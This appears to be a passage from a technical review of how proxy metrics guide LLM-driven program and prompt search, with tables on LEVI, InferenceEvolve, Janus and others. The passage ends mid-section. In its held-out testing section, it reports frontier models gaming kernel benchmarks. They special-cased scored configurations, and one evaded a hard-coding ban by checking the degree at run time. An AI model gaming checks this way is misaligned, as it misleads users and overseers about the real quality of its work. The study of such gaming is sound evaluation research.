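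Two alternatives did much worse. One grouped the problems by their scores, kept a representative of each group, and reached a correlation of at most 0.40. The other chose problems at random, fitted a regression to predict the full score, and never got above 0.07. But that regression was bound to fail, because it had to estimate a weight for every problem from at most 15 prompts. The comparison omits the obvious baseline, the plain average over a random subset, so it is unclear how much LEVI's careful selection adds.

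Tanveer also compared LEVI's final prompts with those from GEPA, an established prompt optimiser that scores candidates on the full validation set.

| Benchmark | GEPA score | LEVI score | GEPA rollouts | LEVI rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.33 | 63.00 | 6,871 | 2,750 |
| IFBench | 38.61 | 46.33 | 3,593 | 1,870 |
| Hover | 52.33 | 49.00 | 7,051 | 2,870 |
| PUPA | 91.85 | 89.73 | 2,426 | 1,275 |
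| Average | 61.28 | 62.02 | 4,985 | 2,191 |

LEVI used less than half the rollouts and finished slightly ahead on average. The lead comes entirely from IFBench, and LEVI averages about 1.6 points lower on the other three benchmarks. The two systems also differ in how they start a search and store candidates, so we can't tell from the table how the subset affected quality. LEVI is competitive with a subset, but it might have done better with the full set. LEVI also goes back to the full set to choose among the late candidates.

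### Evolving a proxy for its rank agreement

*Bi-EZP* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) uses rank agreement as the search score because the program it evolves is a proxy. The task is to choose a neural network design that will be accurate once trained. Training every design takes too much compute, so researchers use "zero-cost" proxies, which are statistics of the untrained network that take only a few passes of data to compute.

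In Bi-EZP, a language model writes a short program that combines four of these statistics into one score, and a numerical optimiser tunes the program's constants. The researchers separated the two jobs because a good formula can look bad when its constants are badly chosen. When the language model chose the constants too, the score's Kendall correlation with accuracy fell from 0.809 to 0.783 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

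The data came from benchmarks that list the accuracies of already trained networks. For NATS-Bench, the researchers drew 1,000 designs at random and used 800 to tune the constants and 200 to select programs by Kendall correlation. They kept the remaining designs for the final evaluation. A run of 20 generations, with 20 new programs in each, compares about 420 programs on the same 200 designs.

Among designs that differ in how their layers connect, Bi-EZP's final proxies had Kendall correlations of 0.809, 0.791 and 0.775 on three image datasets. ECP, an earlier method that combines the same four statistics with a fixed type of formula, had 0.782, 0.771 and 0.740. At 0.809, a proxy ranks about one pair in ten in the wrong order. On five more varied families of networks, Bi-EZP's correlations were between 0.511 and 0.621, so it ranked between a fifth and a quarter of the pairs in the wrong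 order.

Lai and colleagues also used Bi-EZP to guide a search through DARTS, a standard space of image-recognition networks, and trained the network it selected. That network misclassified 2.47% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the network found with ECP misclassified 2.52%, a difference of five images. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, both methods led to an error of 24.7%, though Bi-EZP's network was smaller. Bi-EZP had raised the correlation from 0.568 to 0.621 in the benchmark's DARTS family, but the network it selected was hardly more accurate.

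### Whether agreement lasts as the programs change

Rank agreement is always agreement about particular programs. The search then writes different ones and, if it is working, better ones.

This can go wrong with the small matrix above, where LEVI left out example 2 because every seed did the same on it as on example 1, and example 4 because every seed passed it. Suppose the search later writes a prompt V that passes examples 1 and 3 but fails 2 and 4. V scores 1.00 on the subset, the same as the best seed, but averages only 0.50 over all four examples. Nothing in the seeds' scores showed that a prompt could pass example 1 and fail example 2.

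There is evidence of this problem in a related field, testing language models on fewer questions. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) used the results of 30 models to choose a tenth of a benchmark's questions, then ranked other models with them. Like LEVI, their method favours questions that are informative about the total score and don't duplicate each other. When the 30 models were representative, the Kendall correlation with the true ranking was 0.84. When the 30 came from the weaker half and the test was to rank the top 30%, the correlation fell to 0.51, and the share of reversed pairs rose from 8% to 24%. The correlation for a plain average over a random tenth of the questions fell only from 0.77 to 0.76.

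Seeds relate to later candidates much as the weak models relate to the strong ones. Bowyer and colleagues fitted a regression to the chosen questions, which may explain some of the drop; LEVI uses no such regression. A method that clusters the questions and takes a weighted average fell only from 0.74 to 0.69. Still, earlier models can't bias the choice of a random subset, which makes it more unfortunate that LEVI's test didn't include one.

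LEVI makes the seeds as varied as possible and returns to the full set near the end. Both should help, but Tanveer's test of the rankings doesn't show how much, because the held-out prompts came from the same pool of 24 as the seeds.

Bi-EZP tests this more directly by applying each proxy, unchanged, to families of networks it had not evolved on. The average correlation was 0.515, slightly below the 0.557 for proxies used on their own family. Some single statistics do far worse. MeCo, which measures how redundant a network's internal features are, has a correlation of 0.73 with CIFAR-10 accuracy among designs that differ in their connections, but −0.60 among designs that differ in size. However, these families are fixed collections that nobody had searched for high proxy scores before measuring the agreement. Selecting networks by proxy score can weaken that agreement.

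The best approach in these papers is to measure agreement on programs from the search itself. Of the 21 programs Nian and colleagues used, one was the starting program and the other 20 were a random sample from across a whole search. This check can't be done until someone has run a search.

Even the 0.90 result held only in searches where programs could change how documents get their identifiers but not the training objective, the formula that determines what the model learns from. The researchers also examined five programs from searches that allowed both changes. All five had a higher proxy score than their starting point, but all five made the large model worse than the original program did. In one case, the proxy score rose from 52.1% to 62.9% while the large model's score fell from 85.8% to 76.1%. Across the five, the Spearman correlation between the two scores was −0.80, though the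 researchers say that five programs are too few to claim significance.

Their explanation is that both models have to learn the same identifiers, so better identifiers help both, but an objective that suits a tiny model may not suit one a thousand times larger. Selecting programs by their score on the small model doesn't by itself explain the reversal, because the best program from the main identifier search was selected the same way and raised the large model's score to 90.6%. The researchers conclude that the correlation has to be established separately for each search space.

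The researchers also found that the collision rate ranked the existing programs well, but they refused to search on it. A collision occurs when two documents receive the same identifier. Across the 21 programs, the collision rate had a Spearman correlation of −0.855 with the large model's score, nearly as strong as the proxy's 0.90, and it takes almost no compute. However, a program can avoid most collisions by assigning identifiers at random, which gives the model no information about the documents. The researchers could see this problem from their understanding of what the score measures, but not from the correlation.

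In *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026) doubt that agreement with the full set is the right aim, and they judged subsets by how good the final prompt was. They ran the same prompt optimiser with differently chosen subsets of maths and science questions, then compared the final prompts on the full test sets. Subsets designed to reproduce full benchmark results led to an average score of 66.8, random subsets to 66.0, and the best of the researchers' own methods, which picks the questions the model is least confident about, to 67.6. With larger subsets, the method designed for agreement was narrowly ahead, at 68.0 to 67.9. These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion.

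## Second standard: search guided by the proxy finds good programs

A proxy is meant to help the search find good programs, so the most direct way to judge it is to run the search with it and measure the final program on the true metric. If that program is good, it hardly matters that the proxy misranked some mediocre candidates. LEVI's subsets, for example, ranked prompts only moderately well, but the search using them still found competitive prompts.

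This approach also tests the proxy on the right programs, which are the ones the language model writes when the proxy guides the search. If the search drifts towards programs that the proxy overrates, the final result will be worse and the researchers will see it.

Whether the search's result counts as good depends on what the user compares it with. Comparing it with a run guided by the true metric, with the same settings, shows how much the user loses by not having that metric. Comparing it with an established method shows whether the search was worth running, and comparing it with the starting program shows whether the search made any progress.

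### Proxy-guided searches for causal estimators

*InferenceEvolve* allows all of these comparisons, at least in part. The table gives the final programs' true errors on held-out replicates, from 12 runs of each kind per benchmark. Lower is better throughout:

| Error | Baseline | Truth-guided: best | Mean | Beat baseline | Proxy-guided: best | Mean | Beat baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
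| IHDP, individual effects | 2.41 | 1.22 | 1.39 | 100% | 1.03 | 1.63 | 83% |
| IHDP, average effect | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 100% | 0.074 | 0.084 | 100% |
| ACIC 2016, individual effects | 1.28 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 100% | 1.50 | 2.04 | 0% |
| ACIC 2016, average effect | 0.147 | 0.087 | 0.114 | 100% | 0.156 | 0.170 | 0% |
| LaLonde, individual effects | 0.765 | 0.598 | 0.704 | 83% | 0.693 | 0.754 | 67% |
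| LaLonde, average effect | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.057 | 17% | 0.054 | 0.070 | 0% |
| ACIC 2022, average effect | 23.4 | 14.4 | 22.6 | 50% | 16.9 | 19.7 | 83% |

The baseline in each row is the strongest of several standard methods. On IHDP and for individual effects on LaLonde, it is BART, which adds up many small decision trees. On ACIC 2016, it is a causal forest, which averages many trees built to find differences in effects. The shares are all multiples of one sixth, so the researchers may have averaged the results from the two seeds for each of the six settings before counting.

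On IHDP, the best proxy-guided program has an error of 1.03, lower than the 1.22 of the best truth-guided program. But proxy-guided search has the higher mean error, 1.63 against 1.39, because a sixth of its results were worse than BART and raised the mean. The mean, its standard error of 0.31 and the share of failures imply that the other results averaged between 1.2 and 1.5, about as good as truth-guided search. Every proxy-guided result beat BART on the average effect, so the failed programs got the average effect roughly right but the individual effects badly wrong. That could happen when $\lambda$ is 5 and the average effect dominates the proxy score, though the researchers don't say which settings failed.

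The best of 12 programs is also less useful than it looks, because the researchers could identify it only by using the true errors. Someone working with real data would have to run the search once and accept the result, or choose the program with the highest proxy score. The mean and the share of programs that beat the baseline better indicate what that person would get.

Proxy-guided search clearly fails on ACIC 2016. Its best program has an error of 1.50, against 1.28 for the causal forest, and its mean error is twice that of the truth-guided runs. The starting program was an X-learner, which fills in each person's missing outcome with a prediction and then models the resulting differences. It had an error of 1.225 in the one truth-guided run described in detail. If that figure is typical and the proxy-guided runs began from the same program, every one of them ended with a worse program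 than it started with. In that case, the proxy must have given a higher score to a worse program, because the starting program was in the archive from the beginning.

On LaLonde, proxy-guided search usually improved on BART for individual effects, but only slightly on average (0.754 against 0.765). For the average effect, no proxy-guided program beat the plain difference between the two groups' average earnings. Few truth-guided programs beat it either, so the proxy is only part of the reason.

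On ACIC 2022, both kinds of search improved a lot on the starting program, whose error was about 33. The mean error was 19.7 for proxy-guided search and 22.6 for truth-guided search, but the difference of 2.9 has a standard error of about 2.7, so it could easily be chance. A few bad runs also raised the truth-guided mean; the median of the 12 truth-guided runs was 18.8. The best truth-guided program was better than the best proxy-guided one.

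### Why the truth can be a noisy guide

A search guided by the proxy can find a better program than one guided by the true errors. This is possible because the truth-guided search uses the true errors only on its training replicates, and IHDP had five of these.

Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, show why five datasets are so few. They measured how much the treatment effect varied between people in each of 100 simulated IHDP datasets, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.04 to 51.51. Estimators make much larger errors where effects vary more, so a handful of datasets dominate any simple average.

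Suppose a program has an error of 0.5 on each of four replicates and 8 on the fifth, for a mean of 2.0. Halving the error on the first four lowers the mean to 1.8, and so does reducing the fifth error from 8 to 7. A search that selects on this mean may therefore end up fitting one unusual replicate. ACIC 2016 has a milder version of this problem. Curth and van der Schaar found that error often varied more between replicates for the same method than between methods on the same replicate.

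The proxy doesn't generally avoid this, because the evaluator computes it on the same five replicates. One of its terms, the R-loss, is divided by the variance of the outcomes, so a replicate with enormous effects counts for less in that term, which might steady the search a little. However, the researchers repeated the truth-guided runs with 12 IHDP training replicates instead of five and got similar held-out errors, which suggests that having few replicates wasn't hurting those runs much. The proxy-guided results also varied far more than the truth-guided ones, so the best of them was more likely to be extreme. The 1.03 is therefore good evidence that this proxy can lead to an excellent program, but weak evidence that it guides search better than the truth does.

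### Did the proxy win on three of the four benchmarks?

In their discussion, the researchers write that proxy-guided estimators "outperformed the best baselines on three of the four benchmarks". This is true of the first error they report on each benchmark, for both the best program and the mean, but not if the average effect on LaLonde is also counted. For ACIC 2022, their summary table gives the error of the estimate but not the coverage of the intervals, which was the other half of the task.

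The baselines are also fairly easy to beat. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't tune the standard methods for each benchmark. In a separate test on 50 IHDP replicates, they asked several language models to write an estimator without any search. The programs from GPT-4o and Grok 4 Fast had an average error of 1.86, below BART's 2.41. The comparison is rough because the replicates differ, but it seems a language model can beat this baseline without a proxy.

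Comparing the results with the starting program is a better way to judge what the proxy contributed. By that comparison, ACIC 2022 is the clearest success and ACIC 2016 the clearest failure. IHDP is mixed. In the run described in detail, the starting program's error was 1.61, about the same as the proxy-guided mean, but most proxy-guided results probably had lower error. The researchers don't report the starting program's error on LaLonde.

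### Using a proxy only to choose what to evaluate

In these runs the proxy replaced the true metric completely. When the true metric is available but slow to compute, the search can instead use a proxy to choose which candidates to evaluate with the true metric. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, built such a system for problems in science and engineering, where one evaluation can take hours or days.

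In Janus, a language model reads a description of the problem and writes the proxies as Python programs. Each proxy can include whatever features, equations and conditions seem relevant, and Janus then fits the proxy's adjustable constants to the real results collected so far. This makes good use of scarce data because the language model can put general knowledge of the problem into the proxy before the constants are fitted.

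The researchers tested this idea on a computer network in which many senders transmit at once. The share of lost packets stays low until the network becomes congested, then jumps. They gave several kinds of model the same 12 simulation results and used each to predict, for eight new settings, which number of senders from a list would cause the jump. The language model's formula was off by an average of half a place on the list, and the best conventional model by 2.1 places. The formula already contained the rule that congestion starts when traffic exceeds capacity, which a general-purpose model would have had to learn from the 12 results.

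During a search, Janus works like this:

1. The language model writes a new candidate, building on programs that have already passed a real evaluation.
2. Several proxies score the candidate, and Janus gives more weight to those with a good record on similar programs.
3. The candidate waits in a pool. At intervals, Janus picks one for real evaluation, favouring candidates with high predicted quality, high uncertainty, or code unlike anything tried before.
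4. If the candidate proves valid, it joins the programs that can become parents.
5. The real result updates the records of the proxies that recommended the candidate. After every batch of results, Janus refits the proxies, and from time to time the language model writes new ones.

A proxy's record is based at first on its performance on past results, then increasingly on the quality of its recommendations. After $n$ of its recommendations have had real evaluations, their quality has a weight of $n/(n+\kappa)$ in the record. With $\kappa = 5$, for example, the two measures count equally after five recommendations.

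Step 4 is the main safeguard. If a proxy overrates a program, Janus wastes one evaluation on it, but the program has descendants only if its real score is high enough. Underrating is harder to detect, because a program that is never evaluated has no real score to compare with the proxies' predictions. Janus therefore occasionally sends a candidate straight to real evaluation, bypassing the proxies. Janus also refits the proxies because a fixed proxy can become misleading as the search progresses, which the researchers demonstrate with fluorescent proteins.

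### Scoring a proxy by its top picks

Janus needs a way to decide which proxies to keep. Only a few candidates will ever get a real evaluation, so the researchers score each proxy mainly by whether its top few picks contain the best programs:

$$F = \lambda_R\,(1 - \text{regret}) + \lambda_N\,\text{NDCG} + \lambda_\rho\,\rho$$

Here $\rho$ measures agreement over the whole ranking and has the smallest weight. Liu and colleagues describe the other two measures in words. The usual definitions of these measures are as follows.

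Regret is the true score that the user gives up by relying on the proxy. Regret@3 is the best true score overall minus the best true score among the proxy's top three programs. Dividing it by the range of true scores normalises it, so that 0 means the top three include the best program and 1 means they include nothing better than the worst.

NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, also takes account of the order within the top few. If the proxy's first, second and third choices have true scores $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, then

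$$\text{NDCG@3} = \frac{g_1/\log_2 2 + g_2/\log_2 3 + g_3/\log_2 4}{\text{the same sum for the true top three, in the right order}}$$

The logarithms give later places less weight. A perfect top three scores 1.

In the earlier example of five made-up programs, A to E, the proxy's top three were E, D and C, in that order. Their true scores were 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60, so the right order was D, E, C. Regret@3 is zero because the top three include D, the best program. NDCG@3 is about 1.42/1.46, or 0.97. If the user could run only one real evaluation, they would evaluate E, and the normalised regret would be 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29.

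A proxy can have a positive overall rank correlation with the true metric and still fail to identify the best candidates. Suppose a proxy puts the three best of 40 candidates at the bottom but orders the other 37 perfectly. Its Spearman correlation is still 0.58, yet anyone who used it to choose three candidates for real evaluation would miss all three of the best.

### What Janus achieved

The researchers tested Janus on five design tasks, using simulators as the real evaluators and three random seeds per task. They compared it with a search that had the same budget of real evaluations but no proxies. The table shows how many real evaluations each search needed to reach 99% of the final improvement of the search without proxies.

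| Task | Without proxies | Janus | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly without wearing it out | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Managing queues in a network | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Sending two wavelengths of light to different outputs | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking shops with perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average saving is 59.1%, and Janus also finished with a better program on all five tasks. The two largest percentages come from tasks where the ordinary search needed few evaluations, so one lucky early candidate could have changed them a lot. Janus also used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real evaluation. The extra tokens are worthwhile when an evaluation takes ten hours, but probably not when it takes a second.

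Using a proxy did not always improve the search. A standard statistical model that predicts a program's score from a numerical summary of its code did worse than no proxy on four of the five tasks. Janus was less reliable with a weaker language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the battery task, its improvement averaged 107% over the whole budget, compared with 120% without proxies, although its final improvement was higher, at 206% compared with 188%.

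The proxies improved during the search on all three tasks where the researchers tested this. The researchers fitted the initial proxy and the most trusted evolved proxy to the same real results, then used each to rank the same 40 later candidates, none of which had been used in the fitting. NDCG@3 rose from 0.69 to 0.97 on the battery task, from 0.00 to 0.69 on the queue task, and from 0.61 to 0.92 on the light task. Because both proxies were fitted to the same data, the gains must come from better formulas. The evolved battery proxy, for instance, took account of peak temperature and time spent at high charge. This test is more convincing than one on early programs because the candidates came from a later stage of the search.

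In the experiment most relevant to the choice between standards, the researchers selected proxies by overall Spearman correlation, without the emphasis on top picks, and changed nothing else. On the light task, the final improvement fell from 656% to 405%, a relative drop of 38.3%. On the queue task, it fell from 6.0% to 5.8%, a relative drop of 3.3%. So rank agreement can be the wrong criterion for selecting proxies, even when the aim is to rank programs, but how much this matters depends heavily on the task. Removing any of the other components the researchers tested also reduced the improvement on the light task by between 34% and 48%, and the full system's results on that task varied a lot between runs.

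*BRAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses small pilot experiments in a similar role, for example with fewer test cases or a smaller model. Its system is limited to ten full evaluations. Before each one after the first, it runs pilots, and language-model agents use the results to forecast how new candidates will score. The system then fully evaluates the candidate with the largest expected improvement. On all four tasks, it found better programs than a version without pilots. In a simulated running task, the average normalised score over three searches was 93.5 with pilots and 88.8 without them.

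The forecasts also improved after the pilots, assigning about 1.6 times as much probability to the score that occurred. But the pilots didn't count towards the budget, so the comparison shows a better use of full evaluations and gives little evidence about total computing time. The version without pilots also lacked the agents' explicit hypotheses about why programs do well, which may account for part of the difference.

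### Carrying the verdict to real data

This standard requires the true metric, which was not available during the search. Janus users can still largely meet this requirement, because they can run some real evaluations. In general, a user who can measure the true metric a few times can compare the final programs from several searches. Individual treatment effects cannot be measured at any budget, so this comparison is not possible for them.

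Researchers usually respond by testing on benchmarks with simulated effects, which *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes as a common alternative. They then assume that a proxy that leads to good estimators on these benchmarks will also do so on real data.

The evidence for that kind of assumption is discouraging. *Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński, 2018) tested two ways of building a simulation to choose an estimator for a particular real dataset, in a real setting where each estimator's performance was known. Both were worse than picking at random when the goal was the smallest absolute bias. They did better on mean squared error, but a simple bootstrap, which reruns the estimators on resampled data, was at least as good.

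*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) ranked estimators on 112 semi-simulated datasets and five real ones. For the real data, it used measures that need only observed outcomes, such as the gap between treated and untreated people among the 20% whom an estimator expects to benefit most. Even when both kinds of data were scored with these measures, the rankings on semi-simulated data did not carry over to real data. X-learners were among the best methods on the semi-simulated datasets, while two other families did best on the real ones. Most of the truth-guided programs that *InferenceEvolve* produced for IHDP and ACIC 2016 were X-learners, so those searches may have found programs that suit the benchmarks.

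Panagopoulos also compared a real dataset of nearly 14 million records with a version that had the same people and treatments but simulated outcomes. Several methods did well on both, but the best method was different on each. This may be partly because he scored methods against true effects on the simulated version and observed outcomes on the real one.

Small choices in a benchmark's design can change which method wins. When Curth and van der Schaar changed the IHDP formulas to give the treatment effect a simpler form, the causal forest went from trailing the neural networks to beating them. *Position* (2025), which calls for more rigorous synthetic experiments in causal machine learning, reports similar reversals. With one tool for generating realistic datasets, the best method under one random seed could be among the worst under another.

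All of this concerns the choice between estimators, but the user of a proxy makes a slightly different assumption: that a proxy that guided searches well on a benchmark will also do so on new data. The IHDP and ACIC 2016 results test this directly because both used the same proxy formula. Most searches beat the baseline on IHDP and none did on ACIC 2016, so checking the proxy only on IHDP would have been misleading. Real data could easily differ more from either benchmark than the benchmarks differ from each other.

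Randomised experiments partly solve this problem. Researchers could run a proxy-guided search on LaLonde's survey data and see how close the final program's estimate comes to the experimental result, but each experiment gives only one number for comparison, the average effect.

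## Third standard: the winning program passes a test the search never saw

A proxy that ranks programs well and guides good searches on a benchmark may still select a bad program on a new problem. The most direct check is to test that program on cases not used to select it.

The argument for an unseen test is that a score used for selection can overstate performance. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give an extreme example from machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predicted answers and see how many are right. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The kept submissions are slightly better than chance on the scored questions, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 scored questions and 1,000 submissions,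 the final answers should be right on roughly 61% of the scored questions, but on only 50% of any others.

A program search selects repeatedly on the same cases, so even though language models don't guess at random, the winning program can pass those cases and fail others. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) reports this in searches for programs that reproduce given outputs from given inputs. Of the 42 runs that failed the held-out tests, 36 had a perfect score on the final stage of the search.

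The average score on held-out cases is a fair estimate however the search worked, as long as the search receives no information about those cases. Some benchmarks strictly enforce this separation. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), an AI agent improves a system using validation scores and then submits one final version. A separate grading service runs that version on the test tasks once and sends nothing back. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of its AlphaEvolve documentation, advises users to validate winning programs on held-out data after the experiment.

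### Testing 53 winning programs on a new configuration

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) applied this kind of test to 65 searches for faster GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. Of the 22 tasks, 10 were scientific calculations, such as simulating waves, from a benchmark Gallego had introduced in *Metal-Sci* (2026), and 12 were cryptographic calculations.

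Each search started from a working but unoptimised kernel. In each round, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 wrote one new kernel, and most searches lasted 10 to 15 rounds. The evaluator ran the kernel in three configurations, such as three problem sizes, and measured its speed in each as a share of what the hardware could achieve. The search score was the geometric mean of the three shares, or zero if any answer was wrong. The new kernel replaced the current one only if it scored higher. The model received the speed and correctness results for every configuration.

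After each search, Gallego ran the final kernel in a fourth configuration that the search had not used, such as one with a larger problem, a different prime number in the arithmetic, or data with a different distribution. The search score measured the right quantity, speed, but on too few cases.

Gallego counted a search as a win if its final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting kernel in the search configurations. The win transferred if the final kernel was also correct and at least 5% faster in the held-out configuration. Of 53 wins, 37 transferred and 16 (30%) did not. Of the 16 kernels that failed to transfer, ten were slower than the starting kernel in the held-out configuration, four ran at about the same speed, and two gave wrong answers.

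If the runs were independent, a 95% interval for the failure rate would be roughly 20% to 44%. But the three models worked on the same tasks and faced the same held-out configurations, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The rate also depends on how far each held-out configuration was from the others, which Gallego chose, so 30% shouldn't be read as the failure rate of program search in general.

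### Why the 16 wins failed

Gallego traced every failure to a cause. The table gives one example of each, with speeds relative to the starting kernel.

| Cause | Wins | Example | Search configurations | Held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the tested configurations, slow elsewhere | 9 | Opus, a step in a cryptographic proof | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Wrong answers from code that never ran during the search | 2 | Gemini, a check on table lookups | 36.5× | Wrong |
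| Method suited only to the tested data or sizes | 3 | Gemini, adding points into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| No room for improvement on the hardware | 2 | Gemini, a number-theoretic transform | 1.40× | 1.01× |

In the cryptographic proof, every search configuration used polynomials of degree 2. Opus wrote a fast route for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and a slower general route for everything else. The held-out configuration had degree 3, so it took the slow route. The task description prohibited hard-coding such values. The kernel complied with the wording of this rule because it read the degree at run time, but it then checked whether the degree was 2.

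Gemini's lookup kernel had separate code for two number systems, but the search configurations used only one. In the code for the other, a constant of about nine billion was off by 5, which didn't affect the search score because that code never ran. GPT-5.5's kernel had the correct constant and was 46 times faster than the starting kernel in the search and 27 times faster in the held-out test.

In the bucket task, the search data spread the points evenly across buckets, but the held-out data put about 38% of them in one bucket. Gemini's kernel assigned each bucket to a single worker, so one worker handled all of those points while the others waited. Opus's kernel for the same task fell from 8.36× to 1.18×, which still counts as a transfer even though most of the improvement disappeared.

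The two harmless failures came from real improvements. In Gemini's transform, for example, memory speed limited both the old and new kernels at the held-out size, so the faster calculation made no difference.

The nine narrowly tuned kernels and the two that give wrong answers count as gaming because they treat the scored configurations specially. Nobody prompted the models to do this. Feedback that covers only a kernel's speed in three configurations does little to steer a model toward kernels that also work in a fourth.

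Some of the classifications are uncertain. A language model assigned them, and Gallego reviewed them. A second language model, without seeing the first one's answers, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. Small slowdowns are particularly hard to interpret. In the earlier work, Gallego found a single held-out speed could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions as the processor's temperature and cache contents changed. Comparing the old and new kernels within one session reduces this variation, but a result of 0.97× may still be noise rather than overfitting.

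Gallego also repeated three of the Opus searches. On the proof task, the new winner ran at 0.89× in the held-out configuration, almost the same as before, but for a different reason. It had no special route for degree 2 but used faster arithmetic only for the number system in the search configurations. On another task, the original win didn't recur. Which flaw a search produces therefore depends partly on chance.

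Reading the winning code can reveal explicit checks for the tested configurations, but it would have missed the worst slowdown in the cryptographic tasks. Opus had rewritten a multiplication routine with small lookup tables. The compiled kernel contained three copies of the routine in the tested mode and 15 in the held-out mode, where the tables no longer fitted in the processor's fastest storage. The kernel was 2.10 times faster than the starting one in the search but ran at 0.34 times its speed in the held-out test. It contained no check for the configuration, and Opus never mentioned the held-out mode in its reasoning. Testing only for correctness would also have missed the slowdown, because the kernel's answers were right.

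### When the task description names the held-out case

A held-out case stops being a test if the model can prepare for it. Three of the 12 cryptographic task descriptions named the held-out configuration by mistake. Four winning kernels contained code written specially for it, and all four passed. Because the models had read about that configuration, these passes don't show that the kernels would work in other new ones. Gallego counts the four among the 37 transfers. If they count as failures and the two harmless cases don't, the number of failures becomes 18 of 53, or 34%.

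Gallego then reran the three tasks with each model, once with the original description and once with the held-out configuration removed from it. With the original descriptions, four of the nine winners had special code for that configuration. With the redacted descriptions, the special code disappeared in all four of those task-and-model pairs. In a fifth pair, GPT-5.5 wrote code for the held-out hash width even with the redacted description, probably because that width is a public standard, but it tuned the other widths equally well.

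Seven of nine winners passed with the disclosure, and eight of nine passed without it. Usually the general code was fast enough on its own. The exception was GPT-5.5's kernel for a transform used in the Kyber encryption scheme, which went from 2.31× to 0.68× when the description no longer named the second modulus. Gallego attributes this drop to the redaction, but there was only one run per condition, and the other two models failed the same task with the disclosure and passed it without. The experiment is good evidence that models write special code for a case they have been told about, but weaker evidence of how much this inflates the held-out result.

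Keeping a test case secret is not enough if the model can guess it. For example, many kernels had special code for power-of-two grid sizes. Gallego's held-out sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed two of these kernels because neither size is a power of two.

### How much feedback can inflate a score

Adaptive data analysis provides a mathematical bound on how far a search score can exceed a program's true average. The field studies what happens when people choose their next analysis after seeing earlier results on the same data.

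Suppose a program earns between 0 and 1 on each case, and the $N$ cases are independent random draws from the cases that matter. If someone wrote the program without any information about those draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P(\text{measured average} - \text{true average} > r) \le e^{-2Nr^2}$$

In a search, later programs depend on earlier scores, so the inequality no longer applies directly. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, solve this by counting the possible histories of feedback. If the search receives $k$ bits of feedback about the cases, there are at most $2^k$ histories. Once the model's random choices are fixed, each history determines the next program. One could therefore in principle list all these programs before drawing any cases, and the inequality applies to each of them.

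Gallego counts at most $2^{k+1}$ programs, including the starting one. The chance that any of them is overrated by more than $r$ is at most $2^{k+1}e^{-2Nr^2}$. Setting this equal to a chosen error probability $\beta$ and solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

So with probability at least $1-\beta$, no program's score is inflated by more than $r$. When $k$ is large, $r$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/N}$, so four times as much feedback roughly doubles the possible inflation, and four times as many cases roughly halves it.

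In a ten-round search with $\beta = 0.05$, the model receives one bit per round if it is told only whether each new program beat the current one, so $k = 10$. If it receives three speeds per round, each stored as a 64-bit number, $k = 64 \times 3 \times 10 = 1{,}920$.

| Feedback | Cases | Largest inflation, $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 3 | 1.33 |
| 10 bits | About 530 | 0.10 |
| 1,920 bits | 3 | 14.9 |
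| 1,920 bits | About 67,000 | 0.10 |

With three cases, the number used in the kernel searches, the bound on inflation exceeds 1, which is uninformative because scores run from 0 to 1. A search of 100 rounds, the length *InferenceEvolve* used, would need about 3,650 cases to limit the inflation to 0.10, even with one bit per round. The bound also requires randomly drawn cases, but Gallego chose the kernel configurations by hand.

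A search may inflate its score by much less than the bound. But the bound can't be tightened much without further assumptions, because some searches do inflate their scores at this rate. Gallego simulated such a search with 48 cases of 12 kinds, in which programs could detect the kind of case they were given. Six one-bit comparisons raised the measured score by about 14 points out of 100 without changing the true score. The random guesses in Blum and Hardt's competition also inflate the score in proportion to $\sqrt{k/N}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions.

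Real searches often do better. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, in which 1,785 valid submissions were scored on 3,600 cases. When they checked the submissions against 8,400 private cases, they found little overfitting. They suggest that people who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best learn little about the individual cases. Program search can generalise well too. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) evolved bin-packing rules and tested them on standard problems the search had not used. The rules used between 2.9% and 4.1% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 5.3% for FunSearch's rule.

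For a single program that is already final, the same mathematics (Hoeffding's inequality) limits the inflation to 0.10 with 95% confidence using only about 150 random held-out cases, however long the search was. With one held-out case, the limit is 1.22, which is uninformative. A single configuration like Gallego's can therefore expose a bad kernel, but passing it is weak evidence that a kernel is good in general.

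### Letting the search read the evaluator

Besides returning scores, many systems let the language model read the evaluator's code, including the test cases. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this access on a signal-processing task in which programs remove noise from a changing signal.

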